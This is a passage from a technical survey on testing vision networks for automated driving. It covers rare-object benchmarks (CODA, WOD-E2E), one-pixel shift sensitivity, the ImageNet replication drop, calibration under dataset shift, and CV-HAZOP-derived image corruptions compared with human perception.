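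Selecting the detector's known mistakes worked much worse than selecting by rarity. In a comparison without the more powerful labelling program, the team used the withheld labels to select objects that the detector had missed or recognised with little confidence. Average precision on large vehicles was 34.1%, no better than the 35.5% for random selection, while selection by rarity score gave 48.3%. Many of the mistakes were on hard objects, from which the detector had little to learn.

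Choosing the objects with the largest predicted boxes, a crude stand-in for rarity, gave 49.8% on large vehicles, slightly more than the rarity score. The rarity score did better on vehicles as a whole (88.2% versus 86.5%), which suggests that it also found other kinds of unusual vehicle.

The method left most of the problem unsolved for pedestrians. On the rarest 5%, average precision was 3.8% after random selection, 6.0% after selection by rarity and 11.1% with all the human labels. Many kinds of rare pedestrian may have too few examples even in the full collection. The method also scores only objects that the detector has found, so it cannot rank a person whose costume is so strange that the detector misses them completely.

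### CODA and the familiar classes

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects camera images of corner cases, which are rare or unexpected driving situations that perception handles badly. It draws 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China, and marks 5,937 objects in them that could block the car's path and were new to ordinary detectors. More than 90% of these objects belong to classes that those detectors lack, such as dogs and traffic cones. The rest are unusual examples of familiar classes, such as cyclists.

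The team searched a million Chinese scenes for candidates by grouping laser points into objects, removing the background, and discarding anything a strong detector already recognised as a common object. People checked the rest and kept 1,057 scenes, about 0.1%.

The main score is *average recall*, the share of objects that a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well its box must fit. Cascade R-CNN, trained on the Chinese collection SODA10M, scored 51.6% on SODA10M's own test images. It scored 27.2% on CODA's familiar classes, even though Li and colleagues merged all familiar vehicles into one class, so mistaking a lorry for a car did not count as an error. The best detector in the study scored 12.8% across all of CODA's marked objects.

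Rare appearances probably account for only part of the drop from 51.6% to 27.2%, because the images also come from other cities and cameras. The selection also discarded objects that a strong detector had recognised, so it favoured distant or half-hidden objects as well as unusual-looking ones.

Recent work on CODA mostly tests models that answer in words. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists three tasks in the CODA-LM benchmark: describing the whole scene, describing one marked region and suggesting how to drive. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reports scores of 5.18, 7.25 and 5.62 on these tasks for its model UniVLT. UniVLT had the best score in the comparison for describing the whole scene, while Qwen3-VL, a general model not specially trained for driving, had the best score for driving suggestions. These scores can't be compared with the recall figures from 2022.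 Some models are now also trained on CODA material, including one whose training set was expanded from 37,000 to 184,000 examples. These scenes are less rare for such models than they were for Cascade R-CNN.

### Waymo's long-tail driving scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 driving segments for testing *end-to-end* systems, which go directly from camera images to a planned path. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of recordings, automatic rules and a language model that also reads images selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the original distance.

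Most of the 11 categories concern rare events, such as a car cutting in or a cyclist losing control. Rare appearances are most likely in the categories for special vehicles and "Spotlight" scenes, which the team found by having Google's Gemini model search for unusual objects. The other selection rules rely on automatic detection and tracking, so they can fail to capture an object that the detector missed, as in the 2022 study.

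Since several paths may be reasonable, human raters mark three of them from 0 to 10. A planned path then earns

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the mark of a rated path and d is the planned path's distance from it, divided by the permitted distance. At 40 kilometres per hour or more, the permitted sideways distance after three seconds is 1 metre. A car 1.2 metres to the side of a path marked 10 therefore gets 6.3. The benchmark takes the best result among the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and never gives less than 4.

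The best system that Xu and colleagues report from 2025, Poutine, scored 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) raised the record to 8.079, and Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, raised it to 8.135. Their system starts from a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. It adjusts how strongly that text influences the path, because the text is often wrong and following it can take the car off course.

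The overall score averages 11 categories, which obscures weaker results on unusual objects. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the Spotlight scenes. The Spotlight score is itself an average over many objects, and it measures only the path. A car that swerves correctly around a costumed pedestrian earns full marks even if the network mistook the pedestrian for a statue. The score is therefore a poor guide to what the network recognises, though measuring the path alone may be good enough for safety.

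### What guidewords would have produced

An analyst could apply guidewords to the orientation, size and shape of a lorry. "Reverse", which Zendel and colleagues define as the logical opposite of the design intention, turns an upright lorry into an overturned one. "More", applied to size, leads to the long vehicles on which Waymo's detector did badly. "As well as", which adds an element to the situation, could suggest a car on a trailer. The catalogue offers nothing nearly as specific for a coyote photographed by a new camera.

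"Other than" is again too broad to help much when applied to shape, since it covers both a person carrying a ladder and a person in a dinosaur costume. WildDash's group for unusual variants is just as broad.

A physical description does not help when an object is unusual only relative to the training set. A flatbed trailer was rare for the detector before Waymo's team labelled the additional tracks and less rare after retraining, although its shape, size and orientation had not changed. The flow also gave lower probabilities to vehicles from Kirkland, a mostly rainy location outside the main training data, though many were presumably ordinary cars.

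The catalogue's entries usually describe a deviation from what is "expected", without specifying whose expectation counts. A few mention training. In *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, an annotated copy of the full list, the entry for a light source in an unexpected position lists a lower detection rate as a risk if the algorithm "was trained using old scene data". An analyst who applied that idea to objects would ask which lorries the training set contains, and would have to examine the data to find out, because the guidewords can't provide that information.

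The answers to the three questions are no, yes and yes for an overturned lorry in clear daylight. Light and lens behave normally, a person sees at once what has happened, and "reverse" leads directly to the test. The first two answers are the same for the costumed pedestrian and for a common type of trailer missing from the training recordings, but the third is "partly" for the pedestrian and "no" for the trailer.

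Guidewords have one advantage over searching recordings, which is that they can suggest cases no car has recorded. An analyst with the word "reverse" can ask for a picture of an overturned lorry, although a million frames may well contain none for a rarity score to rank.

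## One-pixel shifts and newly collected test sets

Networks fail on photographs in which no one can identify anything unusual, as well as on those that show something odd, such as an overturned lorry. The output of some networks changes when the picture shifts sideways by a single pixel, and nearly all networks score worse on new photographs that researchers collected in the same way as the original test set. These failures are hard to list in a hazard catalogue because each entry has to describe a deviation from the normal.

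### Why skipping positions matters

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so their output should move when the image moves. This holds as long as the network computes an output at every position, but most networks save computation by keeping only some positions between layers, often every second one. *Max pooling*, a common way of doing this, divides the output into small blocks and keeps the largest number in each.

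Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with a single row of numbers:

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

Taking the larger number in each pair of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 gives 0 1 0 1. Shifting the row one position to the left, with the number that falls off the end reappearing on the right, gives 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Every pair now contains a one, so the result is 1 1 1 1 and the stripes disappear. Many networks finish by averaging the result, which gives 0.5 for the original and 1 for the shifted copy.

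To trace the problem, Zhang splits max pooling into two steps. The first takes the larger of two neighbours at *every* position, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, and this row shifts along with the input. The second keeps every other number, which gives 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1 depending on where it starts.

This is *aliasing*, which also causes the false ripples in a camera's image of a striped shirt. Avoiding it requires at least two samples for each cycle of a signal's fastest variation, according to the sampling theorem. CV-HAZOP applies the theorem to the path from the scene to the digital image. Here the camera may have sampled the scene well enough, and the undersampling happens later, inside the network.

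Networks also downsample the image repeatedly. After five halvings, the output is certain to move in step with the image only when the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives a downsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a widely used network. Counting both horizontal and vertical shifts, only one shift in 3,600 is exactly harmless for that network.

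### A thousand photographs moved by one pixel

The numbers inside a network can change without affecting its answer. To find out how often the answer changes, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and made two almost identical versions of each. They did this in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it for the network, and moved the square by one pixel.
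- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours from the photograph's edges.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

People cannot see the difference between the two versions of an image. One software library's ResNet-50 changed its answer for 14% of the cut-out squares and 29% of the small photographs on black, and another library's did so for 6% and 20%. For the photographs on black, confidence in the original answer moved by an average of 9 percentage points, so near-ties between two labels do not explain all of the changes. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of small change to every image, rather than searching for shifts that would fool the network, as an attacker would.

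These results are surprising because the training software crops each photograph at random places, which shifts its contents and should teach the network to ignore shifts. But this only trains the network to treat shifted versions of the training photographs alike, and those photographs resemble one another. Nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures framed the way photographers usually frame them.

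Two of their measurements support this. When they enlarged the small photographs from about 100 to about 220 pixels, close to the usual size, the share of changed answers fell from about 30% to about 10%. They also judged how typical each cut-out square was by comparing it with the ten most similar training images. The networks' answers hardly ever changed for the most typical squares, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

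Untypical pictures may be sensitive to shifts simply because the network is unsure about them, so any small change can alter its answer. Azulay and Weiss found that confidence does predict sensitivity to shifts, but apparently less well than similarity to the training images does. The error is possible because the network skips positions, and the training data largely determine which pictures it affects.

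### Blurring before skipping

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang inserts a blur between the two steps of max pooling. In the example, each number is replaced by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, which turns 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 into 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every second number now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, depending on whether we start with the first number or the second. The two rows still differ, but both average 0.75, so a network that averages them gets the same result.

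Zhang measured how often ResNet-50 gave the same answer for two random shifts of an ImageNet photograph. Three blurs of increasing strength raised this rate by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring removes detail.

Zhang's blur only partly fixes the problem. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this blur on small photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers, because later layers can bring back the sharp edges that the blur removed. For example, if a row contains a single spike, blurring the row and keeping every other number gives either 0 4 4 0 or 1 6 1 0, depending on the spike's position. Both add up to 8. If the next layer sets every number below 5 to zero, the rows become 0 0 0 0 and 0 6 0 0, and the sums differ again.

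A network that skips no positions avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, and it was completely unaffected by shifts and about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type. For larger images, this takes too much computation.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers, which do not pool in this way, start by cutting the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. A one-pixel shift moves a column of pixels from each patch into its neighbour, so the content of every patch changes. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks.

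Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested large models with shifts like those from a slight turn of the camera. One column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new column enters on the other. They measured how often a random one-pixel shift changed the label, and for how many images at least one such shift did. They also used each model's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same category, and checked whether a shift led to a different picture. The table gives the share of images in per cent:

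| Model | Label changes under a random shift | Label changes under at least one shift | Most similar picture changes under at least one shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 |

DINOv2 is clearly steadier than ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP's labels are no steadier than ResNet-50's. The last column is a strict test because many pictures of the same category are about equally similar. This test matters for systems that pass a model's features to other software.

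Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their program scores every possible crop of the picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the program usually picks the same one. The formula does not have to find the object, and even random weights work. This method reduced the share of images for which some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label from 6.6% to 1.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 84.1% to 82.7%.

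Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt a transformer so that its layers avoid most aliasing. Its predictions stayed the same under 99.5% of random whole-pixel shifts, compared with 91.4% for the original design, and accuracy was almost unchanged (81.8% and 82.0%). The new design needs more computation, and the test shifts wrapped pixels from one edge of the picture to the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and averages its predictions over several positions of the patch grid, which requires running the model once for each position.

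Vision-language models have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o changed its answer for 8% of the shifted pictures, and at least one shift changed its answer for 19% of the original pictures. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. Another model, asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, changed its answer from "yes" to "no" after a shift of two pixels. Answers that stayed the same under all the small changes were much more often correct, so a system could shift a picture and treat a changed answer as a warning.

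GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old, but the problem also occurs in the newer Qwen3-VL family. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found that shifts changed 6% of a small Qwen3-VL model's answers, and that 17% of the images had at least one changed answer. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. The shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so a test that reports only overall accuracy would show almost no effect.

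### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on new photographs of the same kind, rather than shifted versions of the originals. They repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's original test images as closely as they could. They searched the photo website Flickr for pictures from the same period and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select those that showed a given category, following the original instructions. Then they chose 10,000 pictures, ten for each category, and removed those with wrong labels.

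Every network did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance would shift a score by only about one point either way.

A natural suspicion is that researchers had used the old test images for so long that their designs had become tailored to them. In that case the newest networks, which came after the most rounds of tuning, should have gained least on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The two accuracies lie close to a straight line:

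new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each additional point of accuracy on the old images comes with 1.11 points on the new ones, and the networks keep nearly the same ranking. Tailoring to the old images is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lower scores, although an effect that lowers every network's score by the same amount is still possible.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Each picture has a difficulty t and each network a skill s, and the network labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

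accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

In the model, a higher average difficulty μ lowers every network's score but leaves the ranking unchanged. The published scores closely fit a slight increase in μ with the same spread of difficulty. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0% on the new pictures. From that drop alone, the model predicts 72.8% for the best network and 42.9% for AlexNet, and the measured scores were 72.2% and 44.0%.

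What makes them harder is less clear. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool, using pictures that a larger share of workers had selected:

| Test set | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Every picture selected by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected pictures | 93% | +2.1 points |

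All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. The share of workers who matched a picture to its label shows which pictures are harder, but not why. Recht and colleagues mention object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible reasons.

Part of the drop comes from the matching procedure. About ten workers judged each new picture, so some doubtful pictures probably got in because of a few chance votes. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the selection shares again and corrected for this kind of bias, which left only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore reflects a test set that was harder than intended. This is only partly reassuring for a safety engineer, because the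 images a car's camera records on the road are not selected for clarity.

### Simulated fog and new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to 204 networks and 213 test conditions. The paper distinguishes *synthetic* shifts, in which software alters existing pictures, from *natural* shifts, in which the pictures are unaltered but come from a different source. The synthetic shifts include noise, blur, and simulated fog and snow, which resemble the tests an analyst would derive from the optical part of CV-HAZOP.

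More accurate networks usually do better under any shift, so Taori and colleagues subtracted what accuracy alone would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the original images

A network that scores 80% on the old images should score 68.6% on the new ones, according to the line Recht and colleagues fitted. If it scores 70.6%, its effective robustness is the difference, two percentage points.

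Many networks had gained effective robustness against noise, blur and simulated weather, but this hardly carried over to the new ImageNet pictures. Averaged over many corruptions, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted results on new test sets somewhat better than other corruptions did, but networks trained on them still gained little on those sets.

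The same gap appeared with neighbouring video frames, which are a natural version of the small shift. Networks trained to resist pixel changes designed to mislead them were steadier from frame to frame than expected from their accuracy. But on one video collection, ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinarily trained version.

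Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. In the best case, training with 300 million additional pictures reduced a network's drop on the new ImageNet images from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another network trained on the same pictures showed no improvement.

*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that newer models trained on captioned pictures follow a separate trend line, with better results on shifted test sets than conventional networks of the same ImageNet accuracy. Some of that advantage may arise because the shifted images are less unfamiliar to these models. As *LAION-C* (2025) points out, the usual test sets differ from ImageNet, whereas newer models learn from web-scale collections. A sketch that is unusual for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs may be familiar to one trained on much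 of the web.

Recent results still do not support relying on synthetic tests. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pre-trained models do well on datasets with controlled changes but often do worse on real-world ones. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), several transformers ranked differently under synthetic corruptions than under natural shifts, though two of the training methods had only one run each.

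### Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

A lower score would be less dangerous if the network's confidence fell with it, since a car could then slow down. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and computes

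ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the two values in the difference are averages for that bin. Suppose a network gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or 4 points. If only 45 and 20 answers are right on new images and the confidence stays the same, both gaps are 20 points and so is the ECE.

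A low ECE does not make a network useful. If half of all pictures show cars, a network that answers "car" with 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell a car from anything else.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer errors. It recommended *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, T, before the softmax function turns them into confidence. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 1 and 0, T = 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 94% to 74%. The label stays the same because the division doesn't change the order of the scores. Engineers choose T using images set aside from the original collection, so the correction becomes less reliable under dataset shift.

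In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortions grew stronger, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted pictures, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

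### Newer models and their confidence

Newer networks sometimes become better calibrated when the images change. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones. On ImageNet's own test images, the recent networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points. On Recht and colleagues' new images, the recent networks' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

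The improvement comes largely from two errors cancelling out. Accuracy falls faster than confidence in both groups, but the recent networks start out underconfident. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on the original images from 9.4 to 1.6 points, but for EVA, another recent network, it increased the ECE by 3.4 points under the strongest distortions. Calibrating such a network on familiar images can therefore make its confidence less reliable on very unfamiliar ones.

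In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied natural shifts in eight tasks, including X-rays from other scanners and camera-trap pictures from other places. Networks that started from large pre-trained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and combining several networks helped further. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on unshifted images.

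Large shifts still cause large calibration errors. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected ImageNet models had an ECE of more than 55 points on sketches, and a new method often reduced it to less than 15. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images. On images with simulated cloud, the usual correction, temperature scaling, barely changed one model's ECE, from 40.0 points to 40.3. It had been fitted to clear images, so it did not account for cloud.

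### Failures without a visible deviation

When a picture moves by one pixel, the light, the air, the surfaces, the lens and the sensor can all be normal, so the answer to the first of the three questions is no. The answer to the second is clearly yes, since people cannot tell the two versions apart. The answer to the third is narrowly no, though a small addition to the catalogue would change it. CV-HAZOP draws on the sampling theorem and covers the algorithm, so an expert who applied the theorem to the network's layers could have predicted the failure. But a tester who thinks of sampling as something the camera does would test it by photographing a striped shirt. The guideword "where else", applied to an object's position, suggests moving the object somewhere unexpected, which a one-pixel shift does not do. Exposing the failure also requires comparing the network's answers on two nearly identical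 pictures.

Some of the new ImageNet pictures may be darker or more heavily filtered than the old ones, but no one has shown that such a difference caused the drop in accuracy. People can still recognize what most of the new pictures show. People checked the labels, and Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets.

The third answer is again no, more firmly than for the one-pixel shift. Each entry in the catalogue describes one deviation, and Recht and colleagues could not identify one that explained the drop in accuracy, even after measuring it. Working through the optical entries would not have helped much either, because success on simulated noise, blur and fog only weakly predicts success on new photographs. Testing on a second collection of ordinary pictures exposes this failure, and an analyst can ask for that test without a guideword.

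## Tracing a network's error to a cause in the image

Every network scored lower on the new ImageNet photographs, and nobody could name the property responsible. When a network misses a pedestrian in a dark photograph, the darkness may have had nothing to do with the miss, even though it seems the obvious cause. The pedestrian may also be crouching, or standing on a kind of street that the training set lacks.

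### Evidence that a property caused an error

If darkness caused a detector to miss a pedestrian, the detector would have found the pedestrian had the scene been brighter and otherwise the same. In symbols, the network f gives the wrong output for the image x and the right output for x′, a copy in which only the brightness differs. Nobody took the photograph x′, so researchers support such claims with correlations, controlled changes and comparisons with people.

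Testers can look for a correlation by labelling many images by condition and comparing error rates. If a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark images and 10% in bright ones, a tester can expect more misses in the dark. But the dark images may also contain more distant or half-hidden people, so darkness may not be what causes the extra misses. The performance losses WildDash reports for each hazard group have the same weakness.

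A tester can check more directly whether a property of the image caused the error by changing only that property and running the network again. Changing only one property is hard because software that brightens a photograph also amplifies its noise and cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded. A successful change also doesn't rule out other remedies. If brightening the image lets the network detect a pedestrian it had missed, retraining the network may work too.

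If people correctly interpret an image that a network gets wrong, the image held enough information, but that doesn't explain the network's error. *NightSteps* (2026) describes a night scene in New York in which five people all correctly predicted that a pedestrian was about to cross, while Google's Gemini model predicted the opposite. The pedestrian was poorly lit, and a lamppost hid them at one point. The people's answers show that neither problem made the task impossible, but they don't show which one misled the model.

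### Comparing like with like

Correlations are more informative when the groups being compared differ in fewer ways. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) studies a segmentation network on scenes from a driving simulator, which records the distance, visibility and size of every pedestrian. The simulator builds its pedestrians from a set of numbered 3D figures. On figures 9 and 23, the network's average intersection over union was 16 to 20 points lower than on the four figures where it scored highest.

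The team then paired pedestrians built from different figures that were as similar as possible in distance, visibility, size, pixel count and horizontal position. With P for the network's score on a pedestrian, the matched difference is

Δ = average of [P(pedestrian) − P(closest match)]

For figure 9, the gap shrank from 16–18 points to between −3 and 5, so its low score came mostly from the situations in which it appeared. For figure 23, the gap grew from 18–20 points to 22–24. More training images might therefore help with figure 23, but probably not with figure 9.

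Matching balances only recorded properties. The team also left out pedestrians that the network had missed completely, so the result covers only how well it outlined those it at least partly detected. Few real photographs come with records of the properties to be matched. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that hidden leg or hip joints raised pedestrian detectors' miss rates by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 5 for hidden eyes, ears or noses. But people with hidden legs often stand behind vehicles, and the vehicle itself may confuse the detector.

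### Eight hazards from CV-HAZOP

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used CV-HAZOP to choose controlled changes to images, then compared how the changes affected people and the network. They require that any change that doesn't affect people's answers also leave the network's unaffected.

The team kept 954 of the checklist's 1,470 entries. It dropped the "Algorithm" entries, which change the program rather than the image, and entries about time and the number of cameras. Of 50 transformations in two software collections, 45 matched a remaining entry, and 31 of those had a continuous range of strengths. The team chose eight of these, each matching a different entry. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry on the camera's focus.

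The same setting can affect two pictures differently, since brightening improves a dark photograph and spoils a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the damage to each picture with *visual information fidelity* (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives:

Δv = 1 − VIF

They set Δv to zero if the change was invisible or improved the picture. A value of one means that no visual information survives.

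About 2,000 people saw pictures for 0.2 seconds each and answered whether they showed a car. They gave 40,000 answers for altered pictures and as many for originals. The team then estimated the damage at which people's accuracy fell detectably, and the damage at which their answers began to differ from those for the originals. The last column gives the loss of accuracy for ResNet-50 on pictures within the first limit, where the team measured it:

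| Transformation | Limit for accuracy (Δv) | Limit for same answers (Δv) | ResNet-50's loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |

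(For brightness, the paper's text gives limits of 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

A network must be as accurate on altered pictures as on originals, up to the first limit. Up to the second, its answers must stay the same as reliably as they do under the slightest changes. The team tested 13 classifiers on six of the transformations, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence.

That result is less damning than it sounds. To pass the accuracy requirement, a network needs

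estimated loss + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 0

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, so the left side is about 1.45 and the network fails, even though a loss that small could easily be due to chance. With the same standard error, the network could pass only by scoring a full point better on noisy pictures than on clean ones. It scored 99.5% on the clean ones, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have failed.

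The losses on the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures are harder to dismiss, at 0.8 to 8.0 points compared with 0.1 to 0.5 on ImageNet photographs. One network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast that people tolerated. For those errors, the answer to all three of the report's questions is yes, because the contrast departed from normal, people could still answer, and a catalogue entry led to the test.

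The human limits depend partly on how many answers the experiment collects. With fewer answers, a drop in human accuracy is harder to detect, so people appear to tolerate more damage and the requirement becomes stricter. Hu and colleagues also left the catalogue's "Algorithm" entries out of the study, including the one on incomplete models, which comes closest to covering unfamiliar objects.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 14 transformations, 16 categories and 7,718 people. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of damage, and the gap was widest for blur. But three networks did better than people under heavy Gaussian noise (Δv above 0.85), so an image in which people recognise nothing may still contain usable information.

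Shen and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images. Its accuracy on images with glass blur, averaged over all levels of severity, rose from 47% to 65%. Only the training had changed, as with the dark images in WildDash 2.

### What was unusual about 50,000 photographs

Deliberately damaging images cannot show how often bad light causes errors on ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the three images of the same category that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the most confidence, which served as typical examples. The annotators ticked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background or lighting, and described the difference in words. They ticked pose for about 80% of the images, so the team used the descriptions to pick one main factor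 for each image.

The study's main measure is the error ratio:

error ratio = error rate with the factor / overall error rate

For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the highest ratios were about 2.0 to 2.1, for unusual texture, objects blocked from view, and unusual subcategories, such as a minivan among cars. But a factor with a high ratio may explain few errors if it is rare. Texture is the main factor in only 283 (0.6%) of the 46,027 images with a main factor, so at a ratio of about 2, those images account for just over 1% of the errors.

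Lighting is rarer still, with "darker" or "brighter" as the main factor in only 168 images, or 0.4%. Even if the transformer mislabelled all of them, they would make up only about 2% of its errors. Pose, background, colour and pattern are the main factors in 91% of the images. Since no factor has a ratio much above 2, these four must account for roughly 80% or more of the errors.

We can't conclude that optical hazards cause 2% of recognition errors, because the 16 factors leave out blur, fog and sensor noise. Colour, pattern and texture also belong to an object's surface, and counting them as optical raises the share of images from 0.4% to 27%. That seems too broad, since a brown dog isn't a hazard just because the typical images show black dogs. The labels also describe only correlations, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that networks do worst on the factors for which ImageNet's labels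 are least reliable.

In a controlled experiment, randomly altering the colours and brightness of the training images made ResNet-50 better at handling unusual colour and brightness but worse at handling unusual poses. Changes in training can therefore alter the number of errors associated with pose even if the poses in the test set stay the same.

### A mug in 408 places

Graphics software lets a tester change the object itself. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) rendered 3D models of everyday objects to test a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Replacing an object's surface with an animal skin made 90% to 95% of the network's previously correct answers wrong, which agrees with the original cue-conflict experiment.

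The most instructive case is a coffee mug, which the network recognized less well when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the team suspected that the network relied on the coffee to recognize them. To test this, they filled the mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The label stayed the same for every mixture from only 20.7% of viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee, which confirmed their suspicion.

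The effect of the background was harder to isolate because each background also lights the object. Average accuracy was five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard, and accuracy on the mug varied widely across 408 backgrounds. Some failures occurred only under a particular combination of conditions. The network usually recognised an orange at double size, but not in one well-lit mountain scene. Testing size and background separately would have missed this failure.

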